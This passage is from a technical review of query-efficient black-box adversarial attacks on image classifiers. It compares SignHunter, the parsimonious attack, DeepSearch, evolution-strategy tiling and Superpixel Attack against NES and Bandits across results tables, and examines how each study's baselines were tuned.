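If SignHunter still has queries left after it has flipped the sign for each pixel value individually, it moves the image to the vertex it has found and restarts there with new random signs. On ImageNet, it never restarts within 10,000 queries. On MNIST, it restarts after about 1,600 to 2,050 queries, depending on whether the code skips empty blocks.

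The new start takes the search away from the vertices. Suppose a pixel value was originally 0.5, epsilon is 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the first search raised the value to 0.8. A new sign of +1 would raise it to 1.1, which the attack has to clip back to 0.8 to stay in the ball around the original image. A new sign of −1 returns it to 0.5. In this round the pixel value can be 0.8 or 0.5, but not 0.2, the other extreme.

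Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly conjecture that leaving the vertices caused the dip in loss that they saw on the defended MNIST network, but the new random signs could cause a dip by themselves. About half of these signs oppose the changes made by the first search, and they return the affected values to those of the original image. If the loss is linear, this removes about half of the first search's gain, which the second search then recovers by returning to the same vertex. A restart can therefore improve the attack only if the loss is curved. Restarting from a random vertex of the original ball could help tell the two explanations apart, because the loss should dip there too if the random signs are the cause.

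## How many queries did the two attacks save against NES and bandit attacks?

On Inception v3 with an epsilon of 0.05 (0-to-1 scale), the parsimonious attack used about 42% fewer queries than Bandits and SignHunter about 53% fewer, if each failed attack counts as 10,000 queries. Both attacks saved more against NES. The two papers also report larger savings in other tests, but some of those depend on baseline attacks that seem to have been badly tuned. All the results date from 2019 and concern networks of that time.

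### The parsimonious attack in three tests

Moon and colleagues ran three tests. The first, with a budget of 20,000 queries, was on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network whose PGD endpoints they had plotted, a wide ResNet from Mądry's group. The second was an untargeted attack on an undefended ImageNet network, Inception v3, with a budget of 10,000 queries. The third was a targeted attack on the same network with a budget of 100,000, and each image had a random target class that stayed the same for every attack. Epsilon was 8 on CIFAR-10 (0-to-255 scale) and 0.05 on ImageNet (0-to-1 scale). The untargeted ImageNet test used 10,000 images, and the other two used 1,000 each. The networks classified all of these images correctly before the attacks.

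In the results below, the mean and median cover only successful attacks. The last column gives the average over only those images that NES also attacked successfully. The PGD rows show the results for an attacker with access to gradients.

| Test | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries | Mean on images NES broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Parsimonious | 48.0% | 1,261 | 356 | 247 |
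| | Bandits | 38.6% | 1,877 | 459 | 520 |
| | NES | 29.5% | 2,872 | 900 | 2,872 |
| | PGD | 47.2% | 20 | – | – |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Parsimonious | 98.5% | 722 | 237 | 376 |
| | Bandits | 94.9% | 1,030 | 286 | 603 |
| | NES | 80.3% | 1,660 | 900 | 1,660 |
| | PGD | 99.9% | 20 | – | – |
| ImageNet, targeted | Parsimonious | 99.9% | 7,485 | 5,373 | 7,371 |
| | Bandits | 92.3% | 26,421 | 18,642 | 26,421 |
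| | NES | 99.7% | 16,284 | 12,650 | 16,284 |
| | PGD | 100% | 200 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, the parsimonious attack succeeded on 94 more images than Bandits and used a third fewer queries per success. It used 53% fewer queries than Bandits and 91% fewer than NES on the images where NES succeeded. It also succeeded on slightly more images than PGD (eight in 1,000), but PGD ran for only 20 steps. More than half the images survived every attack.

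The two means also show how many queries the harder images took. If the parsimonious attack and Bandits both broke every CIFAR-10 image that NES did, the parsimonious attack averaged about 2,900 queries on the 185 images that it broke and NES didn't, and Bandits averaged about 6,300 on the 91 that it broke and NES didn't.

The untargeted ImageNet test shows the same pattern. Compared with Bandits, the parsimonious attack reduced the failure rate from 5.1% to 1.5% and the mean number of queries by 30%, but the median fell by only 17%, from 286 to 237. Bandits already needed few queries on a typical image, so most of the saving came from images on which it needed many.

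In the targeted test, the parsimonious attack used 54% fewer queries than NES. Bandits came last, although it had easily beaten NES in both untargeted tests. Ilyas and colleagues had published no targeted results for Bandits, so Moon and colleagues had to choose its settings themselves. NES is therefore the more reliable baseline here. Its median of 12,650 queries is fairly close to the 11,550 reported in the original NES paper, which allowed a million queries per image.

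### Smaller perturbations

Moon and colleagues repeated the untargeted ImageNet test with epsilons of 0.01 and 0.03, again with a budget of 10,000 queries.

| Epsilon | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries | Mean on images NES broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Parsimonious | 95.9% | 1,129 | 420 | 537 |
| | Bandits | 91.3% | 1,382 | 520 | 774 |
| | NES | 74.8% | 2,049 | 1,200 | 2,049 |
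| 0.01 | Parsimonious | 81.3% | 2,141 | 1,249 | 852 |
| | Bandits | 72.4% | 2,318 | 1,374 | 1,052 |
| | NES | 48.2% | 3,598 | 3,000 | 3,598 |

"Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization" points out that its attack's lead over Bandits in success rate grows as epsilon shrinks, from 3.6 percentage points at 0.05 to 4.6 at 0.03 and 8.9 at 0.01. However, the saving in queries shrinks. On the images that NES attacked successfully, the parsimonious attack used 38% fewer queries than Bandits at 0.05, 31% fewer at 0.03 and 19% fewer at 0.01.

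The parsimonious attack's lead over Bandits in success rate grows in percentage points as the perturbation limit shrinks, mainly because both attacks fail more often. Its relative advantage in failure rate gets smaller. Bandits failed 3.4 times as often as the parsimonious attack at a limit of 0.05, but only 1.5 times as often at 0.01.

PGD still fooled the network on 99.5% of images at a limit of 0.01, so nearly all of them have a misclassified image within that distance. The parsimonious attack failed on almost a fifth. It may have run out of queries before its blocks were small enough, or some of these images may have no vertex that fools the network.

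### SignHunter on three datasets

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tested untargeted attacks on undefended networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on Inception v3, using 1,000 images from each dataset and a budget of 10,000 queries. They added a third attack for comparison, ZO-SignSGD, which is related to NES but moves along the sign of each component of the estimated gradient. Each cell in the table gives the failure rate and then the mean number of queries over successful attacks. The CIFAR-10 perturbation limits are on the 0-to-255 scale and the others are on the 0-to-1 scale.

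| Dataset | Limit | SignHunter | Bandits | NES | ZO-SignSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L-infinity, 0.3 | 0%, 11 | 68%, 328 | 63%, 235 | 63%, 157 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 12 | 7%, 121 | 95%, 432 | 37%, 313 | 37%, 161 |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 0.05 | 2%, 579 | 7%, 1,010 | 26%, 1,536 | 23%, 1,055 |
| MNIST | L2, 3 | 4%, 1,064 | 59%, 673 | 63%, 361 | 75%, 881 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 127 | 21%, 692 | 39%, 1,202 | 67%, 497 | 80%, 528 |
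| ImageNet | L2, 5 | 23%, 1,986 | 11%, 1,636 | 42%, 1,394 | 52%, 931 |

Under the L-infinity limit, SignHunter had the lowest failure rate and the lowest mean query count on all three datasets. Under L2, it failed least often on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its mean on MNIST looks high only because the other attacks failed on most of the images, so their averages exclude the hard ones.

SignHunter also failed less often than a single FGSM step under the L2 limit on CIFAR-10. It failed on 21% of images, while FGSM failed on 32% even though it used the true gradient. SignHunter's successful attacks took 692 queries on average, about a tenth of what a full search needs.

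On ImageNet under L2, Bandits did better than SignHunter, failing on 11% of images compared with 23% and using fewer queries. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly note that Bandits was more efficient for any success rate above about 35%. *Square Attack* (2019), which presents a later rival, also describes SignHunter's L2 version as uncompetitive with Bandits on ImageNet, though as a premise rather than a new result.

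The cause is probably that SignHunter spreads the L2 perturbation evenly. On ImageNet, this lets each pixel value change by just under 0.01, a fifth of the L-infinity limit. Bandits can make larger changes where the gradient is larger. No attack can concentrate its changes this way under an L-infinity limit of 0.01, and when Moon and colleagues tested Bandits with that limit, it failed on 27.6% of images.

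### Defended networks

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also attacked networks from two public challenges, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, that Mądry's group had set up to test its adversarially trained models. On MNIST, entrants could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the leaderboard ranked attacks by the network's accuracy on 10,000 attacked test images.

| Attack on the MNIST challenge | Accuracy left |
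|---|---|
| SignHunter | 91.47% |
| Images from a generative network | 92.76% |
| PGD on three separately trained copies of the network | 93.54% |
| PGD on an undefended public network | 96.81% |

SignHunter had 5,000 queries per image, half the budget of the other tests, and its successful attacks used an average of 233. It also beat every submitted attack on the CIFAR-10 challenge. Its reported performance was similar on an ImageNet network defended by ensemble adversarial training. This defence trains a network on adversarial images made on other networks, which makes the network resistant to attacks that build their images on a substitute model.

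These results show that SignHunter can work against defended networks, but they don't measure how many queries it saves over NES or Bandits, neither of which was on the MNIST leaderboard. The other attacks on the leaderboard built their images on different networks, without using the hidden network's answers. SignHunter could adjust each image up to 5,000 times, yet it lowered the accuracy by only 1.29 points more than the best of them.

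### The ImageNet results on one scale

Both papers attacked TensorFlow's Inception v3 with an epsilon of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. To put their results on one scale, we can use the formula that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly used for their totals and charge each failure the full budget. With a failure rate $f$ and a mean of $m$ queries over the successes, the cost per image is

$$(1 - f) \, m + 10{,}000 \, f$$

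For the parsimonious attack, this is 0.985 × 722 + 0.015 × 10,000, or about 860. The table also includes the results that Ilyas and colleagues published for NES and Bandits.

| Tested by | Attack | Failure rate | Mean over successes | Mean with failures charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues | Parsimonious | 1.5% | 722 | 860 |
| | Bandits | 5.1% | 1,030 | 1,490 |
| | NES | 19.7% | 1,660 | 3,300 |
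| Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly | SignHunter | 2% | 579 | 770 |
| | Bandits | 7% | 1,010 | 1,640 |
| | NES | 26% | 1,536 | 3,740 |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Bandits | 4.6% | 1,117 | 1,530 |
| | NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 3,570 |

SignHunter is about 90 queries ahead of the parsimonious attack, but that gap is too small to rank them. The two papers' results for Bandits differ by 150 queries, even though both attacked the same network. Part of that difference must come from settings, software or the choice of images, which could also explain SignHunter's lead.

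SignHunter's failure rate was measured on only 1,000 images, so chance could easily put it off by nearly a percentage point in either direction. Each point changes the result by about 94 queries on this scale. The published rate is also rounded. An unrounded rate anywhere from 1.5% to 2.5% would appear as 2%, so rounding alone allows a result between 720 and 810 queries.

The L2 test allows a second rough comparison. SignHunter's L2 attack on ImageNet spreads its perturbation evenly, so it is nearly the same as an L-infinity attack with an epsilon of 0.01. Counting failures, it used about 3,830 queries per image, while the parsimonious attack used about 3,610 at an epsilon of exactly 0.01. This slight lead for the parsimonious attack also suggests that the two are close.

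The choice of network can matter as much as the choice of attack. Ilyas and colleagues ran Bandits on two other ImageNet networks with the same settings, and its mean query count fell from 1,117 on Inception v3 to 722 on ResNet-50 and 370 on VGG16. The two vertex attacks' ImageNet results all come from Inception v3, apart from SignHunter's test on the ensemble-trained network, so they give little indication of how large the savings would be on another undefended network.

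### What goes into "3.8 times" and "2.5 times"

According to the abstract of SignHunter's 2019 preprint, the attack fails 3.8 times less often than the previous best attacks "combined" and uses 2.5 times fewer queries, averaged over datasets and limits. In the published version, O'Reilly and Al-Dujaili instead compare it with "the best combination" of those attacks, which appears to mean the best rival in each of the six settings. The lowest rival failure rates add up to 2.16 and SignHunter's to 0.57, a ratio of 3.8. The ratio would have been 4.9 against Bandits alone and 5.2 against NES alone.

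The headline figure therefore excludes the worst result in the table, Bandits' 95% failure rate on CIFAR-10, and uses the 37% of NES and ZO-SignSGD instead. The same calculation for queries gives about 2.65 from the rounded figures, slightly more than the published 2.5.

Splitting the totals shows how uneven the advantage is:

| Settings included | Rivals' failures divided by SignHunter's | Rivals' queries divided by SignHunter's |
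|---|---|---|
| All six | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| L-infinity only | 12 | 7.4 |
| L2 only | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| MNIST only | about 30 | 8.7 |
| CIFAR-10 only | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet only | 0.7 | 0.9 |

On ImageNet, with L-infinity and L2 results combined, SignHunter failed more often than the best rival and used more queries, because its L2 results outweighed its clear lead under L-infinity. For L-infinity attacks alone, its reported advantage is larger than the headline figure, at twelvefold for failures. But more than half of the rivals' failures counted in the headline figure come from MNIST, so that figure depends heavily on how well the rival attacks were working there.

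### How well tuned were the rivals?

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly write that they did their best to tune the other attacks, and they invite other researchers to supply better settings. They re-tuned the attacks on the artificial mid-grey loss, using 25 images for each dataset and limit and allowing 1,000 queries per image. They confirmed that the tuned attacks behaved as earlier papers had reported, with ZO-SignSGD improving faster than NES and Bandits ending up ahead of both.

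This artificial loss is a poor substitute for a network. It is minus the squared distance to mid-grey:

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - c)^2$$

where $c$ is the middle of the pixel scale. For a quadratic function like this, two mirrored queries give the exact slope along their direction, no matter how far apart they are. Tuning NES on it therefore can't tell a good probe length from a bad one. On a real network, a long probe can miss the local slope, while a short one may produce a difference in loss too small to measure.

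The artificial loss also has the wrong scale. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255, its slope with respect to a single pixel value can reach 255. A network's cross-entropy loss usually changes by only a few units when every pixel value moves by the full epsilon. The learning rate in Bandits multiplies differences in loss, so a rate that suits the artificial loss may be far too small for a network. The rate chosen for CIFAR-10 was 0.0001.

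This can't fully explain the 95% failure rate, because Bandits used the same learning rate on ImageNet and did well there. The attack moves the image along the signs of its running estimate, so it can still work when that estimate is much too small.

The 95% failure rate probably comes from a fault in that run rather than a weakness of Bandits. On the same CIFAR-10 network, Bandits failed on only 39% of images under the L2 limit of 127. Spread evenly, that limit lets each pixel value change by about 2.3, compared with 12 under L-infinity. An L2 attack can concentrate its changes on fewer pixel values, but this is unlikely to make up for having much less room overall. In *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2020), Bandits broke every image on four undefended CIFAR-10 networks within 10,000 queries. The networks and limits were different, so this is only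 a rough check.

NES and ZO-SignSGD may have been poorly tuned for the smaller datasets too. On MNIST under L-infinity, NES failed on 63% of images, yet its successes took an average of 235 queries. It rarely succeeded later, even with thousands of queries left. Tuning with 1,000 queries per image may have favoured settings that make quick progress and then stall.

Another possible explanation is that SignHunter has an advantage against very confident networks. The loss of such a network is nearly flat around the original image, so small probes give an attack almost no information. SignHunter always probes at the full epsilon and can still find a large change in the loss. The MNIST results don't separate the effect of this advantage from that of bad tuning.

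On ImageNet, the re-tuned Bandits had a somewhat higher failure rate under L-infinity than in the original paper (7% compared with 4.6%) but used slightly fewer queries per success. Under L2, it did better than the original on both measures, failing on 11% of images instead of 15.5% and using a mean of 1,636 queries instead of 1,858. There is therefore much less reason to doubt SignHunter's L-infinity lead on ImageNet than its much larger leads on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

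Moon and colleagues tuned their baselines more carefully, searching a grid of settings for both NES and Bandits on CIFAR-10 and at the smaller epsilons. But several of the best values were at the end of the range they tried, so a wider search might have found better ones. At epsilons of 0.01 and 0.03, for example, Bandits did best with the highest learning rate and the longest probe on the grid. In the targeted test, they tuned only two of Bandits' settings, and the learning rate they chose was the lowest they tried.

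The Bandits authors supplied up-to-date settings for the main untargeted ImageNet test, so it didn't depend on a grid search. With these settings, Bandits did slightly better than its published results when queries spent on failed attacks are counted. The parsimonious attack's results also seem easy to reproduce. *DeepSearch* (2019) ran the attack with its published settings and reported a 98.3% success rate with a mean of 660 queries on ImageNet, and 47.4% with a mean of 1,228 on the defended CIFAR-10 network. Both are close to the original results.

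## Do better blocks or a different flipping rule save more queries?

Later attacks changed the blocks, the flipping rule or both, and they usually beat the parsimonious attack and SignHunter in the tests their own papers report. The largest test was of Superpixel Attack, which flips regions of similar colour. On 18 defended ImageNet networks, it broke 16% to 30% more images within 1,000 queries than the best older attack. However, some newer attacks also use a different loss function, and that change alone can save as many queries as a better flipping rule.

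### Random tiles

Meunier and colleagues first tested an attack that uses no search. They divided each image into square tiles, randomly chose plus or minus epsilon for each tile with equal probability, and submitted the result once. With an epsilon of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, this often fooled all three ImageNet networks they tried, though it fooled Inception v3 less often than it fooled ResNet-50 and VGG16.

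Success depended on the number of tiles, and the best number was the same for all three networks and for epsilons from 0.01 to 0.1. This is a little surprising because Inception v3 takes images 299 pixels wide and the other two take images 224 wide, so the same number of tiles gives different tile sizes in pixels.

The linear approximation explains why tiles work better than separate noise on every pixel. Suppose all $n$ slopes have the same steepness $g$. If each pixel value gets its own random sign, the loss typically changes by about $\epsilon g \sqrt{n}$. If the values form tiles of $k$ values whose slopes share a sign, the typical change is

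$$\epsilon g \sqrt{nk}$$

With 36 values per tile, a random guess is six times as powerful. Larger tiles stop helping once the slopes inside them begin to cancel, as they can in SignHunter's blocks. If one tile covers the whole image, the attack can only make the picture brighter or darker, which most networks tolerate.

The query counts from their full attack suggest how often a random guess works. Against VGG16, the vertex-only version with a tile setting of 30 (apparently 30 tiles along each side) succeeded on 99.5% of images with a median of two queries. A search can't learn much from one query, so a single random guess must fool VGG16 on roughly a quarter of images. The median was 20 queries on both ResNet-50 and Inception v3.

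Guessing alone soon stops working, though. Pure random search on Inception v3 took a median of six queries when it succeeded, but it succeeded on only 38% of images within 10,000 queries.

### Searching the tile signs with evolution strategies

An evolution strategy draws random candidates, checks which ones do best, and draws the next candidates closer to those. To apply one to signs, Meunier and colleagues give each tile two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which set the probability that the tile gets plus epsilon:

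$$P(+\epsilon) = \frac{e^a}{e^a + e^b}$$

The attack draws values for all these numbers, draws signs with the resulting probabilities, and queries the model with the resulting image. It then shifts the numbers towards the draws that gave a higher loss. Over time, the probabilities approach 0 or 1, so the signs rarely change between draws. One query can change any number of tiles, so the attack never measures what a single tile contributes.

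Their vertex version uses Diagonal CMA, an evolution strategy that adapts a separate step size for each coordinate. Full CMA also learns which coordinates should change together, which makes it more precise but much slower to compute. The simpler (1+1) strategy keeps only one current solution. It doubles its step size after a success and multiplies it by $2^{-1/4}$ after a failure. Four failures therefore cancel one success, so the step size stays the same on average when one proposal in five succeeds.

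The table gives results for untargeted attacks on Inception v3, with 10,000 images, a budget of 10,000 queries and an epsilon of 0.05. The continuous versions can change a pixel by any amount up to epsilon. In the last column, each failure counts as using the full budget, as in the earlier comparison of the founding attacks.

| Attack | Tile setting | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries | Mean with failures charged |
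|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious | – | 98.4% | 702 | 222 | 850 |
| Bandits | 50 | 95.1% | 995 | 249 | 1,440 |
| Vertices, Diagonal CMA | 30 | 97.7% | 424 | 20 | 640 |
| Vertices, Diagonal CMA | 50 | 97.4% | 485 | 38 | 730 |
| Continuous, (1+1) strategy | 50 | 97.3% | 510 | 63 | 770 |
| Continuous, full CMA | 50 | 99.2% | 630 | 259 | 700 |

The vertex version with 30 tiles used about a quarter fewer queries on average than the parsimonious attack, even when its extra failures are counted. Its median query count was less than a tenth of the parsimonious attack's, but much of that difference comes from lucky early guesses on easy images. An attacker could probably save some of the same queries by submitting a few random tiled images before starting the parsimonious attack.

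The saving disappears as epsilon shrinks. With a tile setting of 50, and counting the queries used in failed attacks, the vertex version needed 14% fewer queries than the parsimonious attack at an epsilon of 0.05 and 10% fewer at 0.03, but 2% more at 0.01.

It did much worse in targeted attacks. With a budget of 100,000 queries, it succeeded on 64.2% of 1,000 images, while the parsimonious attack succeeded on all of them. Full CMA, which could use changes smaller than epsilon, also succeeded on every image and needed a mean of 6,662 queries, compared with 7,184 for the parsimonious attack.

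These results suggest that fixed tiles with only two possible changes per tile leave too little freedom for a targeted attack. Relaxing either restriction is enough. The parsimonious attack still searches only vertices but lets its blocks get smaller, while full CMA keeps its tiles fixed but lets each one change by less than epsilon.

The parsimonious attack also did best on a defended CIFAR-10 network, with an epsilon of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and a budget of 20,000 queries. It succeeded on 42% of images with a mean of 1,130 queries, while the best evolution strategy succeeded on 40.2% with a mean of 1,676. Meunier and colleagues report only continuous versions of the evolution strategies for this test.

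### DeepSearch tests each block once

DeepSearch keeps the parsimonious attack's square blocks but simplifies the flipping rule. It starts from a linear classifier for two classes, which picks the true class when a score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ is positive. As with any linear loss, the attacker can choose the sign of each pixel value's change separately, in this case by setting the value to its upper bound and checking whether the score falls.

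With more than two classes, the attacker treats the true class's lead over each other class as a separate two-class problem. These problems need no extra queries because every query returns the scores of all classes. DeepSearch works on the class closest to overtaking the true one. On the defended networks, it lowers the true class's score instead.

A real network isn't linear, so the vertex that DeepSearch predicts may not fool it. The attack then treats the network as linear around that vertex and tests again. To save queries, it tests whole blocks of pixels and makes only one pass before splitting each block into four.

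DeepSearch shares its starting image, first block sizes and mini-batches with the parsimonious attack. However, it tests each block against the same image and then applies the helpful changes together, so it needs no heap or separate deletion pass.

In the earlier example with blocks A, B, C and D, each block raises the loss when flipped alone, so DeepSearch would flip all four after four tests. Because their effects overlap, the loss would end at 1.25, compared with 1.30 after the eight tests of the parsimonious attack's insertion pass. DeepSearch therefore uses fewer queries but finds a slightly worse combination. It can correct bad flips at the next block size.

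*DeepSearch* compares its attack with NES, Bandits and the parsimonious attack on 1,000 images per network, with an epsilon of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The query budget was 10,000 on ImageNet, where the network was Inception v3, and 20,000 on the other datasets, including SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Each table cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries for successful attacks.

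| Network | NES | Bandits | Parsimonious | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, undefended | 62.4%, 2,157 | 99.2%, 762 | 100%, 337 | 100%, 229 |
| SVHN, defended | 40.5%, 5,574 | 55.3%, 2,819 | 78.9%, 2,174 | 83.1%, 1,808 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 52.8%, 1,360 | 92.6%, 838 | 100%, 339 | 100%, 247 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 30.1%, 4,408 | 39.2%, 2,952 | 47.4%, 1,228 | 47.7%, 963 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 90.3%, 2,300 | 92.1%, 930 | 98.3%, 660 | 99.3%, 561 |

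DeepSearch used 15% to 32% fewer queries than the parsimonious attack and never had a lower success rate. Both attacks use the same blocks, so most of the reduction probably comes from DeepSearch's simpler flipping rule, although the loss function may also contribute on undefended networks.

The medians suggest that a single pass over the large blocks is often enough. On four of the five networks, DeepSearch's median was 196 queries. That is one for each of the 192 blocks plus four more, probably one for the starting image and one after each of the three mini-batches. On the fifth, the defended SVHN network, it was 458, slightly above the parsimonious attack's 423.5.

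After a successful attack, DeepSearch tries to shrink the perturbation. It keeps the same signs and uses binary search to look for the smallest epsilon at which they still cause a misclassification. It then searches for a new vertex in that smaller ball and repeats both steps until a search fails. On ImageNet, this reduced the average perturbation to a little under half of the original epsilon. The query counts in the table exclude this refinement, and an attacker could apply the same binary search to a vertex found by any other attack.

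### How large should the first blocks be?

Moon and colleagues had tested their attack only with larger starting blocks than usual. The DeepSearch experiments also used smaller ones, which is a harder test. On ImageNet, the mean number of queries was 765 with starting blocks 8 pixels on a side, 580 with 16, 533 with 32, 554 with 64 and 580 with 128. The success rate stayed above 99% at every size.

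Starting with blocks that are too small therefore adds many more queries than starting with blocks that are too large. Blocks of side 8 needed 44% more queries than blocks of side 32, while blocks of side 128 needed only 9% more. Part of that 9% could be chance, because the main comparison gives a mean of 561 queries for side 32 instead of 533.

The defended CIFAR-10 network shows the same pattern. Starting with single pixel values took 2,292 queries on average, compared with 963 for blocks of side 4 and 935 for blocks of side 8. The success rate hardly changed.

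### Blocks that follow colour

Squares and bands don't depend on the image's content. In *Superpixel Attack*, Oe, Yamamura and colleagues (2025) instead proposed flipping superpixels, which are connected groups of pixels with similar colours. Oe, Yamamura and colleagues (2023) had already described the attack in a preprint that September.

An algorithm called SLIC finds the superpixels. It spreads starting points evenly over the image and assigns pixels to clusters according to

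$$k = k_{\text{colour}} + \alpha \, k_{\text{space}}$$

where $k_{\text{colour}}$ is the distance in colour, $k_{\text{space}}$ is the distance in the image, and $\alpha$ sets how much position counts. With an $\alpha$ of 1,000, colour hardly matters and the areas become equal squares. Superpixel Attack uses 10. The attacker already has the image, so finding superpixels takes no queries, and it also takes less computing time than running the network.

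Oe and colleagues describe a set of areas with two measures. The first, intra-cluster variation, measures how much the colour varies inside the areas:

$$\text{ICV} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s} \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{p \in s} \lVert I(p) - \mu(s) \rVert^2}}{|s|}$$

Here $N$ is the number of areas, $I(p)$ is the colour of pixel $p$, $\mu(s)$ is the average colour of area $s$, and $|s|$ is its number of pixels. A low value means that each area has nearly one colour. The value also depends on the size of the areas, because the formula divides by $|s|$ outside the square root. An area with four times as many pixels and the same spread of colours scores half as much.

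The second measure, compactness, compares each area with a circle of the same perimeter:

$$Q(s) = \frac{4\pi |s|}{R(s)^2}$$

where $R(s)$ is the perimeter. The score for the whole set is the average of $Q$, weighted by area. A circle scores 1 and a square about 0.79, while a band 224 pixels wide and 7 high scores only about 0.09. SignHunter's bands are therefore far less compact than the parsimonious attack's squares.

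To see which shapes work best, Oe and colleagues attacked a defended ResNet-18 using ten values of $\alpha$, from −1,000 to 1,000, each with and without requiring every area to be connected. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and 500 queries per image. Compact areas with little colour variation gave the highest success rates.

A likely reason is that pixels of one colour often belong to the same object, so their slopes are more likely to share a sign and less likely to cancel. Oe and colleagues don't measure the slopes, so this explanation is untested.

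### The search loop

The flipping rule of Superpixel Attack is close to SignHunter's:

1. Start with every pixel value at plus epsilon and flip the whole image.
2. Divide the image into up to 4 superpixels and treat each colour channel separately, which gives up to 12 areas.
3. Flip the areas one at a time in random order, and keep each flip if the loss is at least as high as the best so far.
4. When every area has had its turn, compute four times as many superpixels from the original image and return to step 3.

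The published pseudocode sets the initial best loss to minus infinity, so the attack always keeps the first flip. In practice, it therefore starts with every pixel value shifted by minus epsilon.

If SLIC finds the maximum number of superpixels each time, the first four levels take 1, 12, 48 and 192 queries, or 253 in all. The next level has 768 areas, so an attack with 1,000 queries almost finishes it.

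Multiplying the number of areas by four instead of two at each level also saves queries. By the end of a level with $N$ areas, SignHunter has used about $2N$ queries, while an attack with a factor of four has used about $4N/3$. After 1,000 queries on a 224-pixel image, the last level SignHunter has finished has 256 blocks of 588 pixel values each, while Superpixel Attack is close to finishing areas that average 196 pixel values.

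### The test on 19 ImageNet networks

Oe and colleagues compared Superpixel Attack with four older attacks on 19 networks, using 5,000 images and an epsilon of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. The four include Square Attack, a random-search method, and Accelerated SignHunter, a 2022 variant of SignHunter.

Their success rate is the share of all images that the network misclassifies after the attack, so it includes images that the network got wrong before the attack. The second column of the table shows how many images each network misclassifies without any attack, based on a list of accuracies on PyPI for RobustBench, the public collection that includes these networks. In the other columns, the first number is the success rate after 100 iterations and the second is the rate after 1,000, with one query per iteration. All figures are percentages. The PyTorch network is undefended and the other 18 have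 defences.

| Network | No attack | Parsimonious | Square Attack | SignHunter | Accelerated SignHunter | Superpixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, ResNet-50 | 44.4 | 48.3 / 56.6 | 49.1 / 56.6 | 50.9 / 52.5 | 49.5 / 50.3 | 53.9 / 60.0 |
| Engstrom, ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 42.4 / 48.9 | 41.7 / 48.2 | 42.9 / 45.1 | 42.1 / 44.1 | 45.3 / 51.8 |
| Salman, ResNet-50 | 36.0 | 41.2 / 47.0 | 40.4 / 46.7 | 42.0 / 44.1 | 41.1 / 43.1 | 44.4 / 50.2 |
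| Salman, ResNet-18 | 47.1 | 52.1 / 58.6 | 51.5 / 58.7 | 52.6 / 54.9 | 52.1 / 54.3 | 56.1 / 62.0 |
| Salman, WideResNet-50-2 | 31.5 | 36.8 / 42.9 | 35.6 / 42.2 | 37.8 / 39.7 | 36.5 / 38.3 | 39.8 / 44.9 |
| PyTorch, ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 33.9 / 72.0 | 47.6 / 84.6 | 50.1 / 80.8 | 38.8 / 55.8 | 47.5 / 87.3 |
| Debenedetti, XCiT-S12 | 27.7 | 31.7 / 37.4 | 30.7 / 36.5 | 32.4 / 33.7 | 31.6 / 33.0 | 33.9 / 39.7 |
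| Debenedetti, XCiT-M12 | 26.0 | 30.4 / 36.0 | 29.4 / 35.1 | 31.1 / 32.7 | 30.1 / 31.9 | 32.8 / 37.6 |
| Debenedetti, XCiT-L12 | 26.2 | 30.1 / 35.3 | 29.6 / 34.6 | 30.7 / 32.4 | 29.9 / 31.5 | 32.3 / 37.0 |
| Singh, ViT-S | 27.4 | 31.2 / 35.5 | 30.1 / 35.3 | 31.4 / 32.7 | 30.9 / 32.4 | 33.5 / 37.6 |
| Singh, ViT-B | 23.7 | 27.1 / 31.0 | 26.4 / 30.4 | 27.6 / 28.8 | 26.7 / 28.2 | 29.2 / 32.6 |
| Singh, ConvNeXt-T | 27.3 | 30.5 / 34.9 | 29.8 / 34.5 | 30.6 / 32.2 | 30.0 / 31.6 | 32.8 / 37.1 |
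| Singh, ConvNeXt-S | 25.9 | 29.3 / 33.4 | 28.5 / 32.8 | 29.7 / 30.9 | 29.0 / 30.6 | 31.3 / 35.3 |
| Singh, ConvNeXt-B | 24.1 | 26.9 / 30.8 | 26.2 / 30.1 | 27.4 / 28.6 | 26.8 / 28.2 | 28.9 / 32.4 |
| Singh, ConvNeXt-L | 23.0 | 25.4 / 29.2 | 24.8 / 28.8 | 25.9 / 27.3 | 25.3 / 26.4 | 26.9 / 30.6 |
| Liu, ConvNeXt-B | 24.0 | 26.5 / 30.3 | 25.9 / 29.8 | 26.8 / 28.2 | 26.4 / 27.6 | 28.4 / 31.9 |
| Liu, ConvNeXt-L | 22.0 | 25.1 / 28.9 | 24.3 / 28.3 | 25.8 / 26.9 | 24.9 / 26.4 | 26.9 / 30.2 |
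| Liu, Swin-B | 23.8 | 26.9 / 30.9 | 26.1 / 30.4 | 27.2 / 28.6 | 26.7 / 28.1 | 28.9 / 32.6 |
| Liu, Swin-L | 21.1 | 24.2 / 28.2 | 23.4 / 27.4 | 24.6 / 25.9 | 23.8 / 25.3 | 26.1 / 29.9 |

On every defended network, SignHunter was ahead of the parsimonious attack after 100 queries and behind it after 1,000. The parsimonious attack probably starts slowly because it measures a mini-batch of 64 blocks before its first flip. SignHunter can flip large parts of the image from the start, but it improved little between 100 and 1,000 queries.

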